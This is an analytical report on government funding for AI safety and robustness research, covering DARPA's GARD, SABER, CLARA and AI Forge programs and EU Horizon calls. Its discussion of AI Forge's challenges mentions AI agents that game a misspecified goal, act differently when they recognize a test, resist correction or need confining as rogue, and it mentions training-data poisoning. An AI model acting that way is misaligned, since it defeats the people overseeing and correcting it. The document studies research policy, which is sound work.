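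The test system, called Armory, lets researchers test a defense against known attacks in realistic scenarios, change the scenarios, and reproduce the results. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM started before GARD and that the program improved. A shared test is valuable because people who invent a defense tend to test it against attacks it can handle. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Google contributed teaching material for developers, and that program manager Bruce Draper wanted private companies as well as the military to use the results.

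GARD met DARPA's standard for success. DefenseScoop reported in March 2024 that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of its tools, and Turek said the program had built state-of-the-art defenses. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists Armory and the toolbox among its testing tools. The office's testing program also includes HEART, a smaller version of the toolbox adapted for military testers.

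A transition shows that somebody wanted the tools, but it doesn't show that the defenses work in the field. After GARD, DARPA wrote on its page for a successor program, *SABER*, that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" because nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in real operations.

The "deception" in GARD's name refers to people fooling an AI system. The program did not address AI systems that deceive people, and it would not have helped with a model that failed without being attacked. Its military focus still benefited outsiders somewhat, because the tools are free and civilian carmakers face the same problem with altered road signs.

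### SABER and CLARA, the current programs

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) continues work that GARD left unfinished. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI systems in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the system. DARPA now wants an AI red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The team will assess autonomous ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

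If SABER's red team easily fools a vehicle, the vehicle's owner will have evidence for delaying its deployment. DARPA doesn't directly serve any one military service, so its red team should be freer to report a failure than the laboratories that depended on Milton Shaw's reactor division were. The public may never hear of such failures, since a list of them would also help an enemy.

The scope is narrow, however. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and other foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The program covers discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things. That suits the vehicles in question, but it leaves out the kind of system examined in most current research on deception and hidden goals. SABER is also supposed to protect soldiers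 using AI, not civilians. Under the program, a weapon would count as secure if no enemy could mislead it, regardless of what it did to civilians when it worked as intended.

CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is closer to Assured Autonomy. DARPA published the call in February 2026. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) argues that the usual practice of adding a logical checker to a finished language model gives only weak assurance. DARPA wants researchers to combine machine learning and automated reasoning from the beginning, so that people can follow the logic behind an answer and check it by proof. Grosof (2026), who manages the program, presents this as exploratory work on new foundations.

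DARPA sets deadlines even for exploratory research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes awards of up to $2 million per project, covering a 15-month phase and an optional 9-month phase. DARPA pays teams when they reach milestones, such as giving a demonstration, submitting a report or competing in a hackathon. Some teams develop new methods, which they must release as open-source software, and others build a library that makes those methods work together. DARPA (2026) planned to start the program in June 2026, so the first phase would end around September 2027.

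CLARA's intended uses include medicine, finance, supply chains and the "kill web", the military's term for a network that connects sensors to weapons. The program also covers certification and operator trust, which DARPA again justifies as ways to get AI adopted. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* explains that AI which people cannot easily verify is slow to reach critical military uses. A proof that a targeting system followed its rules would protect bystanders only if the rules themselves protected them. Logical checks might also restrain a model with aims of its own, which would make CLARA more relevant to advanced AI than SABER, but CLARA's tasks do not include finding such aims.

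### Do the questions end with the program?

The case for DARPA's method is strong where a question has a clear test. XAI required experiments with people, although it would have been easier to publish explanations that looked convincing. GARD gave competing teams the same tests. Assured Autonomy put university methods on real vehicles. A typical NSF safety grant of about $1 million could hardly have paid for a dozen teams and an independent evaluator.

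Participants in the XAI studies were mostly people who played strategy games, including university students, and not intelligence analysts or drone operators. The researchers had good reasons, since they needed many people with similar skills. But the program's military setting did not automatically provide military users, so access to real users is a weaker argument for funding research there than it seems. A civilian funder could have paid for much the same experiments.

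One criticism of DARPA's method is that funding ends on schedule, whether or not anyone has answered the research question. The Pentagon's request for GARD went from $10 million in fiscal 2024 to nothing in fiscal 2025, and soon afterward DARPA was calling the risks largely unknown. Projects can also last longer than a manager's term, and XAI, Assured Autonomy and GARD each had at least two managers. A researcher who wants to study one problem for fifteen years therefore has to keep finding new officials who care about it.

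Even so, research on these questions continued. SABER took up GARD's questions, and CLARA took up many of Assured Autonomy's. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program later funded work on a similar question. Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, a later project, extends the after-action review to military exercises involving several kinds of forces. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without DARPA, but the earlier programs clearly trained people and produced software that others could use.

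Research questions seem to survive when someone in the armed forces still needs the answer or another funder is interested. That favors work on attacks, certification and operator trust, all of which help put a system into service. The question of whether a model has aims of its own is harder to pursue this way, because in 2017 researchers could not easily have set a measurable target for it and no military office was waiting for the result. DARPA's more general calls leave some room for such work. One that was open until November 2026 sought AI that can "behave ethically and morally", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence (AI)*. AI Forge lists control as a topic. A finding that nobody should field a certain kind of system would still be hard to hand over to an office that exists to speed up adoption.

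## What does AI Forge ask of safety researchers?

The Pentagon's AI office is also one of thirteen government sponsors of AI Forge, which DARPA launched in June 2026 with the NSF and CAISI. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, lists the other sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command. AI Forge began with three themes: interpretability and control, which are core subjects of AI safety research, and adversarial robustness, which continues the work of GARD and SABER.

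AI Forge openly bundles safety research with the promotion of AI. DARPA says the program rests on the hypothesis that early research on these themes, which rival companies can share, will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. NSF's program page, *AI Forge*, calls the same idea a principle. The difference matters a little, because a hypothesis can turn out to be false. A project that gave the Navy good reason to delay an AI system would count against the hypothesis, even if it was excellent safety research.

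### Who set the agenda

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. *AI Forge*, DARPA's guide for researchers in the program, presents fifteen research challenges as the group's consensus. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the AI Action Plan. DARPA mentions no university researchers or independent safety organizations at the workshop.

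DARPA consulted universities five months later, when the questions had already been written. *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information, gave them three weeks to describe what they could contribute and to rank the three themes by interest. Nearly 130 universities responded, and their answers could still affect the solicitation.

There is a good case for starting with companies and agencies, because they know which failures have already happened and which systems will soon be in service, while academics can spend years on problems that exist only in a laboratory. But chief AI officers are usually responsible for getting AI into use, and companies want to sell it. Their consensus is likely to omit questions that none of them wants answered, such as whether the armed forces should have a certain kind of system at all.

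DARPA argues that these problems need public money because companies neglect them. *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement, says that many of them have no immediate commercial use. The program's manager, Marge (2026), says in *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically." This seems right for specifically military needs, such as keeping an AI agent from mixing files of different secrecy levels. The argument is less convincing for misaligned goals, which the leading AI companies already study in their own models.

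The companies also benefit from the program. DARPA tells them that they can gain credibility in national security, draw on university talent and "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI, meaning the tools and tests used to check it. A company has an obvious reason to prefer tests that its own products will pass, so the arrangement is a bit like asking reactor manufacturers which cooling experiments the AEC should run. However, the companies do know their models best, and the government sponsors can push back.

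### The fifteen challenges

Several of the challenges concern AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of actions, often using other software. Stripped of their proposed methods, the goals on DARPA's first list are:

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict and explain a model's behavior from the mechanisms that cause it | Build models that know when they are unsure and ask a person for help | Limit the damage from corrupted training data |
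| Find the cause of a failure that follows a long series of steps, without seeing inside the system | Keep a full record of where each part of an AI system came from | Defend against attackers who keep adapting, including other AI systems |
| Produce accurate explanations automatically for different users | Confine an agent that may not be trustworthy | Keep a group of agents working after an attacker has taken over some of them |
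| Let operators trace how an agent sets goals, plans and acts | Correct an agent while it is working | Protect systems that go on learning in service |
| Check the work of AI scientists that surpass human experts | Design tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use | Measure resistance to attack well enough to guide certification |

Most of these meet the narrow definition of safety research. The work on AI scientists is harder to classify. Checking results that no human expert can easily judge is a central safety problem, but DARPA also wants this challenge to advance AI that can plan and carry out research. A proposal could focus mainly on advancing such AI and still fit the challenge.

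The list covers much that DARPA's earlier programs left out, including AI systems with aims of their own. AI Forge's guide describes "failures of intent" and divides them into two kinds. In goal misspecification, the objective that engineers give a system doesn't capture what they want. For example, a supply agent rewarded for having no late deliveries might cancel the ones running late. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns something that works in training but goes badly wrong in a new situation. For example, a scouting drone trained where enemy trucks always kept to the roads might learn to follow roads, and keep following them in places where the trucks drive off-road.

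DARPA goes further in the confinement challenge, where it tells researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy because its learned goals may differ from its operator's. It wants ways to contain an AI scientist that behaves in a "rogue" way. Another challenge covers agents that behave differently when they recognize a test, and includes finding ways to probe for deception. One stated purpose of the control theme is to prepare for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". A researcher who worries about advanced AI could find a serious project here without having to describe their work very differently.

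None of the fifteen challenges is about protecting civilians from a weapon that works as intended, a topic SABER also left out. The challenges don't directly address whether a class of systems is too dangerous to field, either.

### Three questions in two wordings

Here are three of DARPA's questions in shortened form, beside invented versions of how an academic safety researcher might ask them.

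| Subject | DARPA's question, shortened | An academic version |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | How can a secure environment guarantee that an agent stays contained "without degrading mission effectiveness"? | How tightly must people restrict an untrusted agent to prevent serious harm, and how much useful work can it still do? |
| Correction | How can automated controls steer a working agent back on course "without degrading mission performance"? | How can people stop an agent that is doing something they did not intend, and might it resist? |
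| Learning in service | How can engineers protect a system's continual learning from manipulation? | Is it safe for a system to keep learning after people have tested it, and when should they switch learning off? |

In the first pair, DARPA makes performance a requirement, whereas an academic would measure how much of it is lost. The academic cares about usefulness too, since nobody will adopt a form of confinement that makes the agent worthless. But if a team found that reliable confinement makes an agent a third slower, that would be a useful academic result and, taking DARPA's question literally, a failure. In the fuller description underneath, DARPA accepts that performance involves trade-offs and asks for the strongest possible evidence of security instead of a guarantee. Much will depend on which version the people choosing projects use.

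The condition is more worrying in the second pair. DARPA wants people to be able to redirect or pause an agent without disrupting fast-moving operations, but safety sometimes requires disruption. If an agent that proposes targets starts including vehicles of a type nobody approved, the operators may need to stop everything until they know why. DARPA's description of this challenge also leaves out agents that resist correction, although its challenge on confinement accounts for hostile agents.

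The third pair differs most. DARPA's guide states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to deal with the vulnerabilities that follow. Its reason is serious, since retraining a system every few months may be too slow when an enemy changes tactics every few days. But the research should also find out how large the risks are. An attacker who can feed a system bad data for months might gradually corrupt it in ways that no test before deployment could reveal. If no defense against this works, the benefits may not outweigh the risks. A team that expects to reach that conclusion is in the same position as the team behind proposal D in the earlier example, and may decide not to apply.

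At least one other challenge has a similar condition, that defenses against adaptive attackers should make attacks harder while preserving mission performance. The condition is more reasonable there, because an attacker can also succeed by provoking a system into shutting itself down.

Other parts of the guide are more open. The last robustness challenge calls for measurements credible enough to support decisions about certification and deployment, including decisions against them. DARPA also wants people to have "justified confidence" in advanced AI, much as XAI aimed for appropriate trust. But as measures of the program's success, DARPA mentions new techniques, shared tools, common standards, credible benchmarks and a lasting partnership with industry, and does not mention a reduction in accidents.

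### From abstract to award

A Governing Council, which DARPA leads and the NSF co-leads, chooses the projects. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the process and signs the contracts. GovSignals describes the steps:

1. A university joins the AI Forge Forum. It doesn't need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.
2. Riverside Research posts a solicitation, and the university may submit one abstract, of up to five pages, on one challenge.
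3. The Governing Council selects some of the teams for Pitch Day.
4. Those teams present their ideas, preferably in person, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and the team works for twelve months.
6. The team demonstrates its results to the Governing Council.

Each university can submit only one abstract, which favors universities with a single strong group. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley get the same number of entries as the University of Central Arkansas, so the rule may spread the money beyond the usual winners. If a university has several good safety teams, they have to compete for its one entry, and a university administrator has to sign a letter endorsing the abstract. If two abstracts arrive from the same university, only the first valid one is reviewed.

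The program's aim can also influence projects through this home contest, without leaving a record. Administrators want to win, so they have a reason to put forward the team whose idea sounds most useful to the armed forces. Replies to the earlier request for information also went through the universities. DARPA barred individual faculty members from replying, and University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) asked the university's researchers to send their material to a central office six days before the government's deadline. The rule for abstracts does allow a researcher to join any number led by other universities, so a good team that loses at home can look for a partner elsewhere.

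In June, DARPA announced funding of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, but the first cycle capped it at $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. At an overhead rate of 50%, for example, a full award leaves $1 million for research. Computing is in addition to this amount, because applicants estimate separately how much computing power and access to frontier models they need. GovSignals lists no fixed limit for either.

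That is still generous for one year. The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants averaged about $1 million and could last up to four years, so an AI Forge team could spend up to six times as much per year. Few teams will probably win, since DARPA expected to make only several awards annually. Six awards at the cap would cost $9 million, a little less than the NSF program's planned annual budget. If all 129 participating universities applied for those six awards, fewer than one in twenty would succeed.

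A twelve-month schedule favors teams that can start at once and have results by the end, so a group that already has software, students and a half-finished method has a large advantage over one that needs to hire. DARPA had asked universities whether they could sign a subcontract within thirty days, which also favors those with experienced contract offices. A short schedule fits a fast-moving field. Marge notes that companies no longer wait a year or two between major models, and a four-year project may end up explaining a model that nobody uses. But a short schedule suits some questions badly. A team studying whether a system slowly develops bad behaviors over a year of use would have no time left to analyze the results.

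Project leaders (principal investigators) and their co-leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. DARPA had earlier expected to apply this to all key researchers. The first cycle was looser and allowed someone on an H-1B work visa to be a technical lead, though not a principal investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a justification and identity documents. These rules favor established American faculty over professors who recently arrived from abroad, and they give teams a reason to leave out foreign students, since each one adds paperwork to a tight schedule. The rules have an ordinary security rationale, because the projects may use data and problems from the military.

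Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, so independent safety organizations may join only as subcontractors or consultants, and only if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories and the university-affiliated research centers that do much of the Pentagon's specialized work cannot join even in those roles. Excluding them opens the program to people who are new to defense research. But the request for information favored experience with defense work. It asked universities to describe their partnerships with defense contractors and their record of transitions, so a safety group with no military partner would have had little to report.

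The licensing rule is the most favorable to safety research in general. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the software, including in commercial products. Outside researchers can therefore check a tool, and a hospital or carmaker can adopt it. Frontier companies can also build these publicly funded safety tools into their products without paying for them. The rule is worse for universities that hope to earn money from patents, and DARPA told any that could not accept shared intellectual property not to respond. The foreign rivals that the program is meant to outdo can use the work too, which suggests that DARPA cares more about wide adoption than about keeping these methods secret.

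### A shorter list for the second cycle

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the second list, which has nine challenges under four themes. The new theme is AI assurance, which means building an evidence-based case that people can rely on a system. The right-hand column below compares the two lists by subject, since the headings of the second list don't refer back to the first.

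| Second list | Closest match on the first list |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: predict emerging failure | Predicting behavior from its causes |
| Interpretability: establish causal accountability | Tracing failures after many steps |
| Control: enforce authorized bounds | Confining an untrustworthy agent |
| Control: verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Models that defer to people |
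| Control: control autonomous research and experimentation | Part of the challenge on confinement |
| Robustness: preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Defending against adaptive attackers |
| Robustness: sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | Agents that keep working after an attack |
| Assurance: verify scientific outputs that exceed human expertise | Checking the work of AI scientists |
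| Assurance: maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Tests that predict real behavior |

The most important change for safety researchers is that control of AI systems that do research on their own is now a separate challenge. On the first list, it was an example of why confinement matters. The guiding question for the control theme is whether people can keep effective authority over agents as AI capabilities grow. That is very close to how safety researchers describe their concerns, since an AI system that can improve AI is one of the main ways they expect people to lose control.

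The assurance theme also leaves more room for unwelcome results than the first list did. The question is whether people can "justify continued trust" in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. An honest team could answer that they can't, which would give the system's owner grounds to withdraw it. But the challenge concerns systems already in use, so the system might do some harm before the team reaches that answer.

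Corrupted training data, continual learning and the record of a system's components no longer have their own headings, though they could all fit under the broader challenges. The statement that continual learning's benefits outweigh its risks at least no longer opens a challenge. The military purpose is, if anything, more prominent. Three of the four guiding questions mention the mission, and the robustness question is how to preserve "mission capability" while enemies adapt.

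Changing the list of challenges twice a year can keep it up to date with the technology, but it also rewards teams for describing their work flexibly. Unsuccessful teams may apply again if their ideas match the new challenges. A group that proposed work on corrupted training data in the first cycle would probably now describe it as recovery from compromise, and the work itself could stay the same. This is the mildest form of relabeling, and it does little harm when the new description is accurate. It becomes a problem if teams plan only projects they can redescribe every six months.

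### No awards yet, and few public critics

The first cycle had closed by late August 2026, when the program's website showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. In late November the website still carried a notice that the next schedule would appear on October 23. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

Supporters in the alignment field have welcomed AI Forge mainly because it brings the government into contact with researchers and companies, which they see as a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. The argument has some merit, because the armed forces are adopting AI whether or not safety researchers help them. Thirteen agencies sponsor the program, so a successful team would have potential users from the start. It would also get access to frontier models and large amounts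 of computing power, which few university groups can afford.

Officials describe the benefits differently. In NSF's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the agency's technology directorate, predicted that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. The directorate's stated purpose is American competitiveness. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a reliable way to control agents would make them safer and allow the military to use more of them. But the two groups would judge a project differently if it made agents safer but slower.

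AI Forge has drawn little public criticism, but this is weak evidence of approval. There are no projects to criticize yet, and anyone who hopes to apply has a reason not to complain. Researchers who object to military work on principle have presumably stayed away. The closest thing to a published complaint is about *AICRAFT*, another DARPA-funded program, which recruits alignment researchers for short pilot projects. In a discussion of that program, a reader asked who would own the results and what hurdles researchers would face before publishing them.

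AI Forge does well on the first question because of its open licenses. On the second, it requires all work to qualify as fundamental research, a category that American universities generally use for work they are free to publish. But DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified or otherwise restricted information, and it listed publication restrictions among the contract terms that might delay an agreement. The choice would be difficult if a team found a serious weakness in a system already in service, because publishing the finding could help an enemy, while keeping it secret would leave other users of the same model exposed. The contracts for the first projects should show who decides whether to publish.

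## What does EU Horizon money for trustworthy AI pay for?

For AI Forge, DARPA wrote a list of safety problems and offered to pay teams to solve them. The European Union (EU) has mostly relied instead on telling nearly everyone who builds AI with its research money to make the result trustworthy. The money comes from Horizon Europe, a €95.5 billion research program that runs from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission's *EU invests €7.3 billion from Horizon Europe to enhance its competitiveness* (2025) puts the investment in topics that encourage AI development at about €1.6 billion for 2025. Asking every project to be trustworthy helps safety only if it changes what some of them do.

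### How the Commission writes and scores a call

The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes a work program every year or two. The program groups funding under broad goals called destinations, each divided into topics. A topic sets out the results the Commission wants, the budget and the number of projects it expects to fund. Industry has some influence at this stage. Ideal-ist (2025), a network that advises applicants for digital research money, notes that the Commission worked closely with several partnerships on the 2026–27 digital calls, including one for AI, data and robotics.

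Most topics also specify a technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system in normal use). Projects under a 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI had to start at level 2 or 3 and finish at 4 or 5. The scale suits a monitor or a testing tool, but it doesn't apply to a finding that nobody should deploy a certain system.

Outside experts then score each proposal from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria. Excellence covers the ideas and methods, impact covers the expected benefits and the plan for getting the results used, and implementation covers the work plan and the team. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total, but winners usually score far higher.

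For innovation actions, which are projects close to the market, the ranking multiplies the experts' impact score by 1.5, according to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*. This can put a proposal with a better plan for using its results ahead of one with better science. Suppose one proposal gets 5 for excellence and 4 for impact, another gets 4 and 5, and both get 5 for implementation. Each has 14 points before weighting, but the first has 16 afterwards and the second has 16.5.

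Ethics review is separate from scoring, so it can't help a good safety proposal outrank its rivals. Applicants list the ethical issues their project raises, and ethics experts check the proposals that the Commission is considering for funding. The experts can impose conditions, such as stricter handling of personal data, and occasionally block a project. The question about robustness in the proposal template is more likely to affect the score, because reviewers can consider the answer when they judge the methods. But the answer is a small part of a proposal that can run to 45 pages.

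### An earlier attempt to change every project

The EU had already tried to spread a public-interest aim, "responsible research and innovation", through all of Horizon 2020, its €80 billion research program that ran from 2014 to 2020. SwissCore's *A new Horizon for Society?* (2020) describes this as scientists, citizens and others working together throughout a project so that its results fit society's values and needs. The Commission divided responsible research into six parts: public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. It also made it a "cross-cutting issue", meaning it was supposed to matter in every field.

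In *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020) tested whether it did. They read policy papers, calls, proposal templates and evaluation documents from 19 parts of Horizon 2020, and interviewed 257 people involved in the program. They also searched the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects then in the EU's database, using 10 to 12 keywords for each of the six parts.

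Responsible research was prominent in the general strategies, less so in the calls, and largely absent from the criteria that reviewers used, so applicants had little reason to design their projects around it. Many interviewees knew little about it, and people often used the term without a clear meaning. An earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants found that the vast majority did not know the concept. Novitzky and colleagues blame how the Commission carried out the policy, including the policy's conflicts with other goals such as scientific excellence and economic value.

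The keyword search probably makes the failure look somewhat worse than it was. Horizon 2020 required grantees to make their papers freely available, for example, so a team could comply without mentioning open access in its objectives. Binding rules in grant agreements might be a remedy, since this one applied even to researchers who had never heard of responsible research. The study covers a single period, so it can't show whether practice was improving.

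Novitzky and colleagues count €1.88 billion, about 2.4% of Horizon 2020's budget, for more than 1,100 projects related to some part of responsible research. Horizon 2020 also had a dedicated program, Science with and for Society, with a budget of roughly €460 million. Horizon Europe has no direct successor to it. The Commission moved some of its subjects into a part of Horizon Europe that supports research systems across Europe and left the rest to the general calls, where Novitzky and colleagues had found the aim of responsible research weakest.

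### Trust in the calls and in the projects

Two studies suggest that trustworthy AI has had a similar problem. The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* summarizes a study of AI funding from 2007 to 2020, which the research company Eticas did for a foundation that supports civil society groups. Only 30.3% of calls related to AI mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. The Commission tended to treat these as separate subjects of study instead of building them into other calls. Eticas also found that EU officials checked whether grantees had fulfilled their contracts, but didn't assess the projects' effects on society and the economy.

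Counting mentions is a very generous test, since a call can pass with one sentence about privacy. But the period began in 2007, and an expert group appointed by the Commission didn't publish its guidelines for trustworthy AI until 2019. The figure must be low partly because some calls were written before officials were using the phrase. It is also a share of calls, not of money.

Warso and Baumgartner (2025) looked at more recent grants in *Putting money where your mouth is?*, written for the think tank Open Future and a research group in Amsterdam. They read the work programs of Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, a €7.6 billion program that helps businesses and governments adopt digital technology. They also downloaded data on the Horizon projects recorded by September 2024, which accounted for €36.8 billion. They sorted the projects into categories using each project's keywords and software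 that matched similar words.

Only 3.93% of the AI projects also fell into the category for trust. The call texts often mentioned trustworthy AI and human autonomy, but Warso and Baumgartner concluded that the mentions were mostly "add-ons that check boxes". This is their judgment from reading the texts rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened to responsible research.

The 3.93% covers only research whose keywords match the trust category, so it isn't safety's share of EU AI research. It leaves out robustness or explainability research without matching keywords, and it can include projects that don't reduce any harm. Warso and Baumgartner warn that the software sometimes misread words with several meanings, and that projects were more likely to match categories with more keywords.

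Even a few percent of Horizon can be a lot of money. Brandizzi's blog post *Horizon AI Fragmentation*, based on the same database, reports 2,065 AI-related projects with an average grant of €3.16 million. If 3.93% of those concerned trust, that would be about 80 projects and €250 million. This estimate is rough because the two analyses used different keywords to identify AI. Spread over almost four years, it would be somewhat more per year than the $34–51 million estimated for trustworthy AI in the NSF's computing directorate in 2024.

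There is no official figure for how much Horizon money goes to trustworthy AI. Warso and Keseru (2026), in *From Frameworks to Factories*, found that the EU has no consistent way of labeling AI spending, and AI has no budget line of its own in Horizon Europe. The nanotechnology audits found that a spending category is unreliable without instructions for using it, and Horizon Europe lacks a category even for AI as a whole.

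### A topic that asked for robust AI

The Commission sometimes writes a funding topic about trust itself, such as *Explainable and Robust AI*, which opened in April 2024 with €15 million. According to DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024), a copy of the official text, the Commission called trustworthiness "an unresolved, fundamental scientific challenge" for generative AI. It wanted systems that perform safely in ordinary conditions and can detect when those conditions no longer hold.

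The Commission also accepted that this could reduce performance. Researchers could aim for an "acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency", whereas DARPA wanted several AI Forge problems solved without any loss of mission performance. Under the EU topic, a method that made a medical AI system slightly less accurate but much better at recognizing unfamiliar cases would have been a good result. Much of the work would count as safety research even in the narrow sense, though a project that only made a system more reliable would also have fitted the topic.

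Researchers submitted 131 proposals, and reviewers judged 92 of the eligible ones good enough to fund. Those 92 asked for €673 million, about 45 times the available money. The Commission funded three, and the cut-off was a perfect score of 15.

With a cut-off that high, a small doubt about one criterion is enough to lose the grant. Reviewers may well doubt a project on a new problem, such as detecting models that hide their goals, because it has no established method and no company waiting for the result. The shortage of money would therefore bias selection towards teams with a familiar method and an industrial partner, even if none of the reviewers cared about competitiveness.

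Competition was weaker for some topics that aimed to advance AI. In the same 2024 round, a topic on large AI models drew 27 proposals, and DevelopmentAid reports that two won, with a cut-off score of 14.5. A €45 million topic in 2026 on generative AI for the aerospace, drug and telecommunications industries drew 18 proposals, and three were funded, with a cut-off score of 13.5. Proposals of sufficient quality for that topic requested only four times the available money. Competition was weaker partly because fewer teams can manage a €15 million project than a €5 million one, and some of the 131 teams may have relabeled ordinary machine learning. Still, 92 fundable proposals for three grants suggest that Europe is shorter of money for robust AI than of people who want to work on it.

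### What the January 2026 calls bought

In January 2026 the Commission opened two digital calls worth €307.3 million. *UK businesses and academia eligible for new EU funding on AI* (EEAS, 2026), an announcement from the EU's diplomatic service, describes €221.8 million of this as dedicated to "the development of trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) services and innovative data services". According to the announcement, the money would also support robotics, quantum technologies, photonics (technology based on light) and virtual worlds.

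The topic budgets in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027* (2025) give a different impression. Grouped by subject, the eighteen topics in the two calls come to:

| Subject | Budget (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Generative AI for industry, and basic AI research | 62.0 |
| Virtual worlds | 46.8 |
| Access to data and compliance with data rules | 46.5 |
| Robotics | 43.0 |
| Quantum technology, photonics, chips and materials | 40.5 |
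| AI agents | 38.0 |
| Open-source internet software | 24.5 |
| Local digital models for disaster warning | 6.0 |
| **Total** | **307.3** |

The phrase "trustworthy AI" in the announcement seems to come from the title of one destination, which covers data services and "trustworthy artificial intelligence services". Only €71 million of the €221.8 million is under that title, and it pays for open-source internet software and for easier, legally compliant use of data. Some of this belongs to trustworthy AI in the broad sense, because good data rules protect people's privacy, but none of it is mainly about making AI systems safer.

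Judging by their titles and stated aims, none of the eighteen topics is mainly for safety research in the narrow sense. The closest is the €38 million topic on AI agents. GOV.SI's *Cluster 4 digital 2026*, a set of Slovenian government briefing notes, lists the topic's main aim as better "autonomy, robustness and reliability". The suggested research includes agents that plan for themselves, have longer memories, or work together in groups. Robustness would make these agents safer, but greater autonomy could make their failures more serious. Even if all €38 million counted as safety research, it would be 12% of the two calls' funding.

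Counting topics can miss safety work inside individual projects. Ideal-ist's *Next-Generation AI Agents for Real-World Applications in the Apply AI sectors* reports 83 proposals for the agents topic, and some of those teams may well want to study how agents fail. But the budget covered about two projects, so a safety proposal would have had to beat dozens of others that promised more capable agents.

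The €17 million for basic AI research pays for a network of leading institutes that will plan the next five years of AI research. Long-term safety questions could fit in that plan, but the Commission's text for the topic never mentions safety, trust or ethics. The Commission does ask reviewers to consider extra criteria under implementation, including whether each institute has at least ten AI research groups and its own premises. So it can add aims to the scoring, and here it added size. A small group that specializes in AI deception would do badly on that measure.

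The destinations' titles have also changed since 2024. The topic on explainable and robust AI was part of a destination for "human-centred and ethical development" of technology, under the heading "Leadership in AI based on trust". In 2026 and 2027, the main AI topics belong to a destination for "open strategic autonomy", the EU's term for depending less on other countries. The destination with "human-centric" in its title funds virtual worlds and technical standards. The introduction to the work program still contains promises to make AI safer and tackle its misuse, much like the promises of responsible research in Horizon 2020's strategies.

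### What the funded projects do

In June 2026 HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, presented six projects at a workshop on robust and trustworthy AI. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes them. The last column of the table below shows whether each project counts as safety research under the narrow definition.

| Project | What the researchers are building | Safety research? |
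|---|---|---|
| TRUMAN | Defenses against attacks on an AI system's security, privacy and fairness | Yes |
| FAITH | A method for assessing how trustworthy an AI system is, from design to use | Mostly |
| AIXPERT | A platform that makes different AI models explain and account for their decisions | Partly |
| HumAIne | Systems in which people and AI learn from each other and work together | Mostly not |
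| EXTRA-BRAIN | Explainable, energy-efficient networks modeled on the brain | Mostly not |
| TURING | Generative models that follow the laws of physics, for example in weather simulation | No |

TURING shows how broadly the word "trustworthy" is used. Its researchers want a model that simulates turbulence without breaking the laws of physics and reports how uncertain it is. This is careful science that would be useful to nuclear engineers, but the reliability it seeks is part of making a good simulator. None of the six descriptions mentions models that deceive people or escape their control.

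The projects have the access to users that supporters of bundling hope for. Each of the six teams plans to test its work in at least three settings, and four will include healthcare. The FAITH team will try its assessment method in seven fields, including transport, education and robotics. The tests could show that a method that works in a factory fails in a hospital, which would be useful to both regulators and the partners.

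Two earlier networks had a clearer safety agenda. TAILOR began in 2020 with about €12 million from Horizon 2020. It connected more than fifty institutions that wanted to combine machine learning with logical reasoning, partly so that people could check a system's conclusions. The network produced a research roadmap and an online handbook explaining concepts such as robustness, fairness and accountability. ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in 2022, led by a German cybersecurity center. Its research agenda focuses on three main problems: guaranteeing that a system is robust, training models on private data without exposing it, and keeping people in control of decisions. ELSA also ran public competitions, including one on malware detectors that have to withstand attackers.

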